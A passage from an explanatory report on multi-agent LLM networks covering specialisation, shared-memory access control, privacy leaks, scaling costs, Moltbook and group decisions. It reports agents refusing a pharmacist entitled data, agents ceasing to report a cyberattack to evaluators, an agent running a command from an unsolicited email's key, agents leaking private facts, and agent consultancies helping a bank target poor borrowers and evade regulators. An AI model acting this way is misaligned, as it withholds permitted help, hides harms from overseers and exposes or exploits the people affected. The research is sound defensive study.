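Training can also change a habit in every role at once. Zarov and colleagues put their agents in a simulated situation where other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. The agents refused throughout training, but they stopped reporting the attack. Early on, an agent told the evaluation team about it in 77% of runs, and by the end none did. The agents could see each other's messages, so they may have influenced one another. Still, having several agents did not keep the reporting going once the model they shared had lost the habit.

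A different company's model or a pharmacist would give the clinic a more independent check. Even a drug reference that the agents had to consult would help, because it would put the correct rule into their contexts without changing the model.

### Agents that know different people

If memory can make specialists, agents that serve different people should gradually start to act differently. In Ji and colleagues' village, agents did treat their own clan differently. Proposals within a clan about who should do what made up 34.2% of the total, and proposals between clans made up 6.9%. But the researchers had assigned the clans, so the agents didn't have to learn these loyalties from experience.

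In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) followed six agents with lasting memories for about twelve weeks. The agents had internet access and a budget but no assigned task. Each could rewrite the files that described its identity, which it reread every time it woke. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another wrote essays and sold a book of them to a stranger for $5.

The agents' dealings with people affected how they behaved. One agent accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. Afterwards, the agents began to keep a trust level for each contact. They also took on different roles in their shared chat, where the first agent to join became the one the others addressed most.

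Masumori and colleagues measured how distinct the agents had become by turning the agents' texts into embeddings and scoring how well they separated by agent. The score is near 0 when different agents' texts are mixed and approaches 1 when each agent's texts form a tight cluster. For work the agents did unprompted, the score rose from near 0 in early April to a peak in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level. For the shared chat, it stayed near 0. This fits the idea that a common audience keeps agents alike, but none of the six agents had an audience to itself, so the experiment didn't test whether separate audiences make agents differ.

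The six agents also ran on different models from the start: two on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on Gemma. In late April, while the score was rising, the researchers also removed instructions telling the agents to behave as assistants and instead described them as artificial life. Comparing the two Claude agents would have come closer to testing identical models, but the published score covers all six agents together.

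The clinic could run a cleaner test by starting two instances of the same model with the same prompt and tools. For a month, one would talk only to doctors and the other only to patients, and then both would get the same new case. If only the instance that had talked to patients asked about painkillers, its audience would have changed how it worked. If the habit moved when the two instances swapped notes, it would have been stored in those notes.

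Copying both sets of notes to both agents would then remove most of the difference and probably make each agent better at the job. The clinic should share lessons like "ask about painkillers" this way, but it can't share what particular patients have said in confidence. Specialisation by audience may therefore last longest where agents are not allowed to share what they know.

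## Can agents share information without telling the wrong people?

Agents become more accurate by pooling what they know, but sharing too freely exposes secrets. A network that serves several people therefore needs a way to decide who may receive each fact.

### When a disclosure is proper

Sorting facts into private and public doesn't work, because some facts, such as a kidney test result, are neither. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a better approach in 2004, called contextual integrity. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) explains that privacy in this sense means that information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. Whether a disclosure is proper depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which someone gave it.

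| | Kidney result to the doctors' agent | Kidney result to her employer's agent | Painkiller to the doctors' agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Records agent | Records agent | Patients' agent |
| Recipient | Doctors' agent | Employer's agent | Doctors' agent |
| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Kind of information | Test result | Test result | Medicine she takes |
| Terms | For her treatment | For her treatment | In confidence |
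| Proper? | Yes | No | Only if she agrees |

The employer's agent may have a good reason to ask when she will be away, and the clinic could reply that she has an appointment on Tuesday afternoon. The agent has no good reason to learn the test result. The painkiller is a harder case, because doctors normally learn what medicines their patients take. This disclosure is improper only because of the terms, which the patient can change by giving permission.

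### A memory with changing permissions

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared memory system for people whose permissions differ and change over time. One graph links each user to the agents they may use, and another links each agent to the resources it may reach. Users also have private stores that nobody else can see. Every stored item has a permanent record of which agents contributed to it, which resources they used and when.

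When an agent produces information, a write policy determines whether to store it and whether to share it. When someone makes a request, a read policy checks the origin of each item against the links that exist at that moment. It returns only what those links allow, sometimes edited.

A simple read policy would check every link behind an item. If *G*(*t*) is the set of links between users and agents at time *t*, and *H*(*t*) the set of links between agents and resources, user *u* can see a shared item only if

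(*u*, *a*) ∈ *G*(*t*) and (*a*, *r*) ∈ *H*(*t*)

for every agent *a* and resource *r* that the agent used to produce the item.

Suppose a temporary doctor working at the clinic on Monday may use both the records agent and the pharmacy agent. That evening, the clinic withdraws his access to the records agent.

| Item in the shared store | Recorded origin | Monday | Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
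| The reduced dose is on the shelf | Pharmacy agent, stock database | Visible | Visible |
| This patient's kidney test calls for the reduced dose | Records agent, patient files | Visible | Hidden |
| Set aside the reduced dose for this patient | Both agents, both sources | Visible | Hidden |
| The same instruction, retyped by the pharmacy agent | Pharmacy agent, stock database | Visible | Visible |

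The old items disappear from the temporary doctor's view because one of the links they depend on is gone, so nobody has to find and delete them. The permanent doctors can still read them. The last row shows how this can fail. When the pharmacy agent retyped the instruction, it listed only its own database as the source, so the temporary doctor could still read the copy after the permission ended.

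Software can track where information came from through several copies if every copy goes through it. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, and correctly traced all 50 test chains, each four steps deep, back to the agents that had written the items. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells MemClaw. No memory system can take back information that someone has already read. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants and third parties, found that deletion and access controls didn't always restrict information consistently for different users.

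### Rules in software

A builder can enforce permissions with ordinary software or rely on the model to hold back what it shouldn't say. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, a memory system from Microsoft, chose software for the moment of retrieval. Each memory has an owner and a label, and user *u* can retrieve memory *m* only if

*m* is public, or *m* is private and *u* owns it

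AIM applies this rule inside the search index, before ranking any results. This keeps another user's private memories from ever reaching the model, so no clever question can make it reveal them.

The weak point is that a language model decides whether to label each new memory private or public. Johnson and colleagues tested five models on 672 simulated interactions with 93 users. GPT-5.4 did best, giving the expected label 96.0% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 89.5% of the time. Even at 96%, a store of 10,000 memories would contain about 400 wrong labels. Some of these errors would only hide a useful public fact, but others would show a private fact to everyone.

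Two labels are also too few for the clinic. AIM could show the kidney result to its owner alone or to every user, including the employer, but could not limit it to the people treating the patient. Johnson and colleagues suggest limiting some public memories to particular groups in future.

*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that treats a memory as private unless it is clearly labelled as readable by other agents. In 450 trials with private memories, the system exposed none of them. This mostly confirms that the software follows its rule. The protection still depends on identifying the user correctly, and Lum and Zhang found that using an agent's identifier in place of the user's could mix up different people's memories.

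An access rule also protects data only on the routes where the service applies it. Margalit and colleagues found that an agent could request a memory from MemClaw by its ID number. MemClaw then checked that the agent belonged to the right organisation, but did not apply the narrower limits between agents within it. The operator fixed this during the study. A clinic whose system had the same fault could keep its patients' records from other clinics but still let any of its own agents open them.

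### Relying on the model's judgement

The alternative is to put everything into the model's context, including who is asking and what the rules are, and rely on the model to answer accordingly. This is risky because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers train most language models to talk to one user at a time, so the models don't learn to keep track of which information belongs to whom. The report adds that models handle access rules worse as conversations get longer.

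*GATEMEM* (2026) compares this approach with several kinds of searchable memory. The benchmark has 91 simulated episodes set in medicine, offices, education and households. An average episode has 13 people and 223 messages, in which people state facts, change who may know them and ask the agent to forget things. Someone asks the agent a question at each of 2,218 hidden checkpoints. About a third test whether the agent gives authorised people complete, current answers, about a third test whether it withholds protected information, and the rest test whether it stays silent about details someone has asked it to delete.

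The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the medical episodes.

| What the model works from | Useful answers | Access failures | Forgetting failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Search results | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Search results, with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| Mem0, a separate memory system | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% |

An access failure means that the agent either leaked something or failed to refuse or redact its answer, so some failures leaked nothing. Adding access rules to the search prevented about 27 failures in 192 tests, but it also reduced the number of useful answers by about 58 in 210. In one example, the system refused to give a pharmacist a list of medicines that the pharmacist was entitled to see.

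On the office episodes, however, useful answers rose slightly, from 74.0% to 76.0%, while the same rules cut access failures from 29.8% to 19.9%.

The model leaked less when it had the whole history than when it had only search results, probably because a search can find a fact but miss the later message that restricts who may know it. The benchmark's tests on an older model fit this explanation, since retrieving too few messages left out evidence the model needed to withhold information safely.

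But having the whole history did not make the model reliable. In the office episodes, GPT-5.4 had an access failure in 33.9% of tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better, with failure rates between 7.8% and 19.3% across the four settings. Newer models may improve on this, but even a 7.8% failure rate would hardly be acceptable in a hospital.

Results varied even more when agents were asked to forget a detail. With the whole history, GPT-5.4 failed 2% to 11% of tests, depending on the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, older model, failed 65% of the office tests. The benchmark checks only what the agent says after a deletion request, so an agent could pass even if the detail remained in its database.

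### Agents of different users

In the benchmark's episodes, one assistant serves everyone. Wang and Jiang (2026) built AgentSocialBench to test what happens when people have their own agents. It has more than 300 scenarios with invented users. In one, two people's fitness agents plan joint workouts, and one agent must not reveal its user's heart condition. In another, a person's health agent must tell that person's social agent which foods to avoid at a dinner, without revealing the diagnosis.

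Another model judged how many of the private facts in each scenario an agent had stated or hinted at. Without privacy instructions, agents of different users leaked 14% to 29% of these facts, depending on which of eight models they ran on. A single user's agents leaked 40% to 67% to each other. Wang and Jiang suggest that the boundary between two people is more obvious than the boundary between two parts of one person's life. The clinic should therefore not assume that facts are safe among its own agents just because those agents all work on the same patient's case.

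Wang and Jiang conclude that more capable models do their tasks better but also leak more. Their figures support this only loosely. Kimi K2.5 completed 93% of tasks and had the highest leakage rate between one user's agents (67%), while GPT-5 Mini completed 68% and had the lowest (40%). But Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks (94%), and its leakage rate was 50%. A model can apparently leak less without doing its tasks any worse.

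Instructions can also backfire. Wang and Jiang told agents how to replace sensitive facts with vaguer ones, such as describing a cancer diagnosis as health considerations that limit activity. Some agents then discussed the subject when they would otherwise have said nothing about it. Wang and Jiang call this the abstraction paradox. A vague statement is safer than a precise one, but the listener still learns that there is something to ask about.

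### Leaks without an attacker

Agents sometimes reveal private facts when nobody has tried to obtain them. Priyanshu and colleagues put 2,533 agents on a simulated Reddit-like discussion site for 25 simulated days. Each agent's prompt contained roughly 97 invented details about the person it served, such as health, job and finances. In the part of the experiment where nobody planted messages to encourage disclosure, about 2,500 of the 111,000 posts and replies revealed something private. The researchers call this an upper bound because the model that judged the posts could only approximate what was improper.

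A reply leaked 12.8% of the time if the previous reply had also leaked, and 1.6% of the time if it hadn't. Priyanshu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents follow each other's example. That may be part of the reason, but the topic probably matters too. More than 16% of contributions leaked in a community for introductions, compared with less than 2% in some technical ones. A reply that follows a leak is more likely to be in a discussion that invites personal details, so it might have leaked anyway. The principle of least privilege would have kept most of these details out of the prompts, since an agent doesn't need someone's credit score to chat on a forum.

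Information can also reach the wrong people through shared memory. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary use alone can carry one user's information into another user's work. The harm is often a wrong answer rather than a revealed secret. Suppose one of the clinic's doctors tells a shared agent to allow 30 minutes for new patients. If the agent saves this as a general rule, it will also allow 30 minutes for the new patients of a colleague who needs only ten.

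Ordinary use can expose secrets as well. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments. The agent saves them in a shared "playbook" because they help it do its job. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and gives away her unpublished work. Each step is reasonable, but the agent has no way to tell which useful lessons are confidential.

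### What a recommendation gives away

A filter can stop an agent from sending a protected fact, but the recipient may still work it out. Suppose the patient took her last painkiller on Monday, and her agent tells the doctors' agent only that Tuesday won't suit her. The message doesn't mention a medicine, so a filter that looks for medical details would let it through. But the doctors' agent knows the rule about painkillers and may guess the reason.

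How good the guess is depends on how often patients object for other reasons. Suppose 10% of patients have taken the painkiller too recently and their agents always object to Tuesday. The agents of the other 90% object only when the patient is busy. If *q* is the share of those other patients who are busy, then after an objection, the chance that the patient has taken the painkiller is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*q*)

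| Other patients who object to Tuesday | Chance of a recent painkiller after an objection |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the objection reveals nothing about the patient, because the chance that she took the painkiller stays at 10%. But this is only because every agent objects to Tuesday, so the clinic could never treat anyone on that day. An objection protects the patient because it depends on whether she took the painkiller, but that also means it reveals something about whether she did.

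An agent can also infer information that its permissions don't let it see. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes software that checks every request an agent makes to a calendar or website. If an agent may see this week's calendar but not next week's, it can still infer that there will be a meeting next week from one marked "weekly" this week. Sharma and Grossman accept that access control can't prevent this, since the agent has opened only what it was allowed to open.

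A badly worded refusal can still reveal protected information. In one of *GATEMEM*'s medical tests, a family member asked whether a patient had a dermatology chart or one for a sexually transmitted infection. The right response was to refuse. Two memory systems labelled their answers as redacted, but one then confirmed the dermatology chart and the other confirmed the infection chart. At least one must have been wrong, and either answer could have harmed the patient. In the benchmark's medical tests with GPT-4o-mini, indirect questions of this kind caused more access failures than direct requests for protected facts.

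*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), however, tested whether agents could reconstruct secrets from indirect evidence and found no confirmed case. The study allows that a more capable attacker might succeed, and it did not cover recipients who combine what each has seen. Combining information is the greater danger in a large network. For example, the employer's agent might learn from the patient's calendar that she will be at the clinic on Tuesday after two, and from the clinic's website that one doctor uses that time to start a particular treatment. Neither source reveals her treatment by itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that small leaks can add up this way without any one organisation being able to notice.

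### What confidentiality costs

According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), agents in most current systems either share all their memory, which leaks private information, or keep separate memories, which prevents them from learning from each other. The survey suggests giving different roles different views of the same memory. For example, a project manager's agent could read a summary of a developer's work without seeing the code.

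Such limits reduce an agent's usefulness much more in some settings than in others. On GATEMEM's medical episodes, GPT-5.4 lost about two useful answers for every access failure that the rules prevented, while on the office episodes it lost none. Better software could recover the part of the medical loss that came from refusing people who were entitled to an answer, but it can't recover what an agent loses by withholding a fact that the decision depends on.

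*Who Remembers What?* (2026) studies memory shared between users. It reports little leakage in its own tests but still recommends access controls, a privacy review and consent before anyone's experience is added to a shared memory.

For the clinic, consent is the most practical of these. The patients' agent could explain to the patient why the painkiller matters and ask whether it may tell the doctor. If she agrees, the agent can properly share the information and the doctor can plan around the painkiller. If she refuses, the agent can still object to an unsafe date without giving a reason, but it should warn her that the doctor may guess why.

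## How cost, accuracy and structure change as a network grows

Four agents can keep each other informed with little planning. In a hospital with a thousand agents, an agent that is allowed to share a fact still has to get it to the right one, and how hard that is depends on the network's topology.

### Links and relays

In a mesh, the number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Four agents have 6 links, 100 have 4,950 and 1,000 have 499,500. A hub connects 1,000 agents with 999 links, but most messages then need a second handover.

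Suppose each handover from one agent to the next keeps a message intact 98% of the time, independently of the others. After ten handovers, 82% of messages are still intact, and after fifty only 36%. The table applies this to 1,000 agents. Each manager in the tree has up to ten agents directly below it.

| Topology | Links | Most links for one agent | Longest route, in handovers | Chance of arriving intact by that route |
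| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mesh | 499,500 | 999 | 1 | 98% |
| Hub | 999 | 999 | 2 | 96% |
| Tree | 999 | 11 | 6 | 89% |
| Chain | 999 | 2 | 999 | Almost 0% |
| Shared store | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 98% |

The mesh's short routes require agents to read a lot. If each of 1,000 agents sends one 100-token message to all the others, every agent has to read about 100,000 tokens, and the whole network reads about 100 million. With a hub, the agents send their messages only to the coordinator, which could answer everyone with a single 100-token message. The network would then read about 200,000 tokens in total, but the coordinator would still have to read about 100,000 of them.

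In a tree, no manager has to read more than ten reports at a time, but each has to condense them into one. If the patients' agent is at the bottom, the painkiller reaches the top only if two managers in turn include it in their reports. Each agent in a chain has even less to do, but a chain is poorly suited to sending news across a large network. A shared store has short routes and few links, but an agent has to find the entry it needs among everything the other 999 have written.

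The 98% is an illustration, and the handovers may not be independent, because a message that confuses one agent will probably confuse the next. Agents can avoid much of the loss by forwarding the original text, which software copies exactly. The sender can also send copies by two separate routes. With ten handovers on each route, at least one copy arrives intact 97% of the time, but if the copies differ, the receiver has to work out which one is right.

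### What a larger team costs

The most extensive controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, three agents work alone and the system simply joins their answers. In the centralised design, a coordinator directs three agents for up to five rounds. In the decentralised design, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid design has a coordinator but also lets the agents message each other.

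They ran these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks covering web research, financial analysis, office work, programming, command-line tasks and crafting objects in Minecraft. One model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark. A turn in the table is one step of reasoning and response.

| Design | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Extra turns compared with one agent |
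| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% |

On average, the extra turns achieved almost nothing, but the results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralised team 63.1%. This work is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the centralised team 28.2% and the independent agents 17.0%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved the stone into place. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, even though all the agents could already see it.

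Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on token counts in the logs. By the simpler measure of failed tasks, independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams failed at about the same rate as a single agent.

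### A ceiling of three or four agents

According to Kim and colleagues, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Their formula for a team of *n* agents is

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents this gives 157 turns. All the systems had the same reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per task. A single agent that takes 7.2 turns therefore has about 670 tokens per turn, while a team that takes 157 turns has about 30. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning, and they call this a hard ceiling.

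The evidence for a ceiling at that number is weak. Every team in the main experiments had three agents, with or without a coordinator, so team size hardly varied. The formula therefore treats differences between designs as if they were differences in size. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three debating agents took 26.1, so the number of turns depends heavily on the design. The figure for ten agents also lies well outside the range that the formula was fitted to.

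When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven. A coordinated team running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five agents.

The budgets may also have been less equal than reported. The hybrid team completed almost as many tasks as the single agent, but only a fifth as many per thousand tokens. It must have used many more tokens in total, so the equal budget probably left out much of the communication between agents. The ceiling also applies only if adding an agent leaves less of the budget for the others, and a company willing to pay more could increase the budget instead.

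They also built a statistical model to predict how well a system would do from 20 parameters, including the number of tools, the ability of the AI model and several measures of coordination. It explained 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. A simpler version, with only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing to the predictions. The number of agents had no statistically significant effect by itself (*p* = 0.49), and neither did the extra turns, the number of messages per turn or the amount of duplicated work.

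Kim and colleagues' practical rule is that teams stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. The part of the statistical model behind this rule is significant before correcting for the relatedness of results from the same benchmark (*p* = 0.004), but not after (*p* = 0.105). They still call the rule their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's success rate remains significant after the correction. But that term mostly reflects that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. Better support comes from the programming and command-line benchmarks, where the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

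The statistical model was better at choosing among the five designs than at predicting scores, and it picked the best design for 87% of the cases that were not used to fit it. It did worse with three newer AI models that Kim and colleagues tested on web research, because it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three and that design was not the best for any of them.

| Model | One agent | Best team |
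| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

These gains fit the 45% rule. They also suggest that better models don't automatically make teams useless, although newer models have since replaced all three.

### More agents or more experience

A hospital that wants better results could also keep its network small and let the agents learn from past work. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave teams a memory called LLMA-Mem. It records each task and which agents are good at what, and after every few tasks it turns methods that have worked repeatedly into short procedures. The researchers tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on the same 16 research tasks. The table shows the average score out of 100 for the finished work.

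| Model | One agent | Three | Five | Seven | Tokens used by seven agents compared with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 6.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 6.7 times |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 61.0 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 75.7 | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 5.0 times |

Only Qwen3-next-80B gained much from a larger team. For the other three models, a team of seven agents used at least five times as many tokens as a single agent, and the score changed by little more than a point. Differences that small aren't meaningful with only sixteen tasks. Wu and colleagues' main measure shows larger gains, but half of it is a communication score, which is poorly suited to judging an agent working alone.

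The gains from experience were also modest. Over 100 tasks in each of three fields, teams with the memory scored higher on the main measure than teams without it in 11 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than 2.5 points. The largest gain was 5.9 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 on research. In the test of team size, scores rose as the teams worked through the tasks. But every team in that test had the memory, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from experience and how much from the order of the tasks.

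Adding experience probably used fewer tokens, but the saving is hard to quantify. Wu and colleagues say that LLMA-Mem cut token use by up to 171.7% compared with other memory systems. Token use can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably divided the saving by LLMA-Mem's own, smaller use.

Wu and colleagues also compared private and shared memories on coding tasks with Qwen3-32B. Agents with private memories scored 49.7 for their finished work, compared with 46.8 for agents sharing one memory. They think a tester has little use for a programmer's notes, which seems plausible. But changing how often the system wrote new procedures moved the score by up to 3.8 points, so the 2.9-point gap is weak evidence for keeping memories private.

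Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams, with up to 32 agents. The teams ran on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and built eight web applications. They used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, and the researchers call this the most efficient size.

That is a strange definition of efficiency. Suppose one agent needs 100,000 tokens to build an application, while a team of eight needs 400,000. Each team member uses half as many tokens as the single agent, but the application costs four times as much. In the experiment, total token use also rose with every increase in team size, so the single agent was always cheapest. A larger team might still be worth paying for if it worked faster or produced better software, but token counts don't measure speed or quality.

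In a well-known book, Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project can make it later. Following his advice, Wu, Liang and Hu propose a team of AI specialists around one coordinator, which limits direct messages between them. This larger team's work was about as good as that of existing designs and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer.

None of these experiments used nearly as many agents as the thousand in the hospital. Silo-Bench tested networks of up to 100 agents, and accuracy fell as the networks grew, though the amount of data grew too.

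### An open network of agents

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened for AI agents in late January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people were only supposed to watch. The site gives some idea of what happens when a very large number of agents can contact each other and nobody assigns them a task or a topology.

The site soon reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found only 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented in the first 12 days, about 1% of that number. Their data was incomplete, so the true figure is higher. The median time between the active accounts' first and last activity was under two and a half minutes.

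*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days. Most active agents belonged to one connected group, in which the average path from one agent to another was 2.9 steps, but they rarely had back-and-forth conversations. Although 95% of posts received a comment, often within seconds, 93.5% of comments received no reply. If one agent had replied to another, there was only about a 20% chance that the second had ever replied to the first, compared with 30% to 70% in some human social networks. About a third of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates accounted for 16% of the total.

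Price and colleagues report a much lower rate of returned replies, about 1%. Their data included comments on posts but not replies to those comments, so it missed most places where an agent would naturally answer.

Hubs formed quickly on Moltbook. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped the replies among 17,417 accounts on 2 February and found that the top 10% received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Holtz found that the busiest agents interacted mostly with quiet ones rather than with each other. The result looks like a hub-and-spoke network, but the popular agents aren't coordinators, because they receive many comments without dividing up work or passing on results.

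The hubs didn't last, either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) ranked the agents each day by how much attention they received, giving more weight to attention from popular agents. Fewer than ten stood out on any day, and they were different agents on different days. The top few agents' share of attention also fell sharply after the first days, so the early studies may have measured Moltbook when attention was unusually concentrated.

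### Whether the agents influenced each other

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents responded to votes. They took an agent's posts in batches of ten, picked out the most and least popular posts in each batch, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. The next posts were not closer, and shuffling the votes at random gave almost the same results.

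In a second test, Li and colleagues compared what agents wrote before and after commenting on someone else's post. The agents' own posts became no more similar to that post than to a random one from the same day. The researchers also asked on the site which agents were influential. The answers showed no agreement on anyone, and some referred to things the agents had made up.

These tests work only for agents that posted many times, so they leave out most accounts. They also measure changes in what agents write about, which is a narrow kind of influence. An agent could use advice from a comment to fix a program for its owner and still post about the same subjects as before. The results do suggest that popular agents were not drawing the others towards their own subjects.

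It is also uncertain how many accounts were agents. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report about a security flaw that the company Wiz discovered. The flaw suggested that Moltbook did little or nothing to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person. Li and colleagues assume that no people took part, but someone could have written posts directly or used a simple script to run thousands of accounts. Many of the copied messages advertised cryptocurrencies, as one would expect from such scripts. Hou and Ji call Moltbook a hybrid system because people also wrote the agents' instructions.

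If a few people produced much of the activity, the averages may understate how responsive the real agents were. All four studies cover the site's first weeks, so they can't show whether longer conversations or lasting leaders developed later.

### A population is not yet a network

Moltbook's million sign-ups are a poor measure of the size of its network, and so is any count of the agents a company is running. A company might run 30,000 agents at once, each doing a separate job for a different customer. That count measures how much work the company can do at the same time, but if no agent can read anything another has written, there are no links between them.

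The number of possible links is also misleading. If those agents could all message each other, they would have about 450 million links but might use hardly any. In Holtz's data from Moltbook, fewer than 0.2% of the possible reply links between active agents existed. A better measure of a network's size is how many agents change what they do because of information from another agent. An operator could estimate this by blocking a sample of messages and checking whether the receivers make different decisions.

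### How the four views compare

Patel expects copies of a model to coordinate with almost no overhead, which would let a very large firm have few managers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, coordination added a lot of overhead, as teams of copies needed far more turns than a single agent. But those copies communicated in text, whereas Patel's would also exchange internal states. The independent design's poor results are weaker evidence against him than they seem, because the system joined the agents' answers together without choosing the best one.

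On the crafting and programming tasks, a single agent beat every kind of team on average. Teams did better on financial analysis, and the newer Gemini models did much better in teams on web research. Yan and Anthropic similarly found in practice that extra agents help most when the parts of a job don't depend on each other.

These results apply least to specialists with separate access, because Kim and colleagues gave every agent the same tools. The clinic's fourth agent is useful because it can get information the others can't, whether or not teams of four identical agents use their tokens well. A fair test would add agents, each with access to a new source, and measure when the information from another agent is no longer worth the resources needed to consult it.

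Moltbook most resembles the network of personal agents, since many of its agents wrote about "my human". Supporters of the personal-agent view expect most agents never to deal with each other, and on Moltbook most didn't. But they also expect agents that do make contact to answer, bargain and reach agreements, which rarely happened there. The agents had little reason to do so, since they had nothing to arrange and lost nothing by ignoring a reply. A more informative test would be to give the agents of a thousand patients something to trade, such as clinic appointments, and measure whether the share of successful swaps rises or falls as more patients join.

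## Does a network behave as its members do?

Connecting agents can change what they decide as well as what they cost. A network may do something most of its members would reject, even if every message arrives intact and no agent is malicious.

### A decision that most members reject

Suppose the clinic's treatment is safe only if the patient's kidneys can cope with it and the painkiller has left her body. Three agents judge both conditions.

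| Agent | Can her kidneys cope? | Has the painkiller gone? | Treat her? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition wins by two votes to one, so a clinic that counts votes on the conditions will treat the patient. If it asks the agents directly whether to treat her, two of the three vote no.

How the votes are counted matters even if the agents are equally reliable. Suppose each agent is right about each condition 80% of the time, independently of the others. When the treatment is safe, voting on the conditions approves it 80% of the time, and voting on the treatment approves it 70% of the time. When one condition fails, voting on the conditions wrongly approves the treatment 9% of the time, and voting on the treatment does so 7% of the time. The clinic could therefore make its network more cautious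 by having the agents vote on the treatment, without changing any of the agents.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit study such cases in their work on group agency. A group that decided each question separately by majority vote would accept both conditions and still reject the treatment, which is inconsistent. To stay consistent, it needs a procedure that sometimes overrules most of its members, so its judgements are partly its own. Tomašev and colleagues cite this work in suggesting that AI agents could form group agents, whose beliefs and aims may differ from those of any member.

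It makes sense to call a network an agent if it holds consistent judgements over time and acts on them, as a company does. Moltbook would not qualify, since its accounts mostly ignored each other. A network can be an agent in this sense without being conscious. If it is one, testing its members one by one can't establish how it will behave.

### Companies made of agents

Shen and colleagues gave the same jobs to single agents and to their AI consultancy and software team. The consultancy had ten jobs, each modelled on a case in which a United States federal agency took action over harmful conduct. The software team's two jobs were to build a news recommender from articles that included misinformation and to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In every job, the client's business goal conflicted with ethical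 behaviour.

One client was a bank that earned most from borrowers who refinanced often or paid late fees, many of them from poor households and minority communities. A single agent refused to help target these borrowers and proposed fairer loans. A consultancy recommended that the bank concentrate on areas where households earned less than $45,000 and prepare documents to defend the practice to regulators.

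Seven AI models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, a document that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. Shen and colleagues evaluated the software without graders, by running it and measuring views and misinformation, or cost per patient and missed cases of sepsis. The table shows how many points out of 100 the organisations scored above or below single agents. Both Opus models are versions of Claude.

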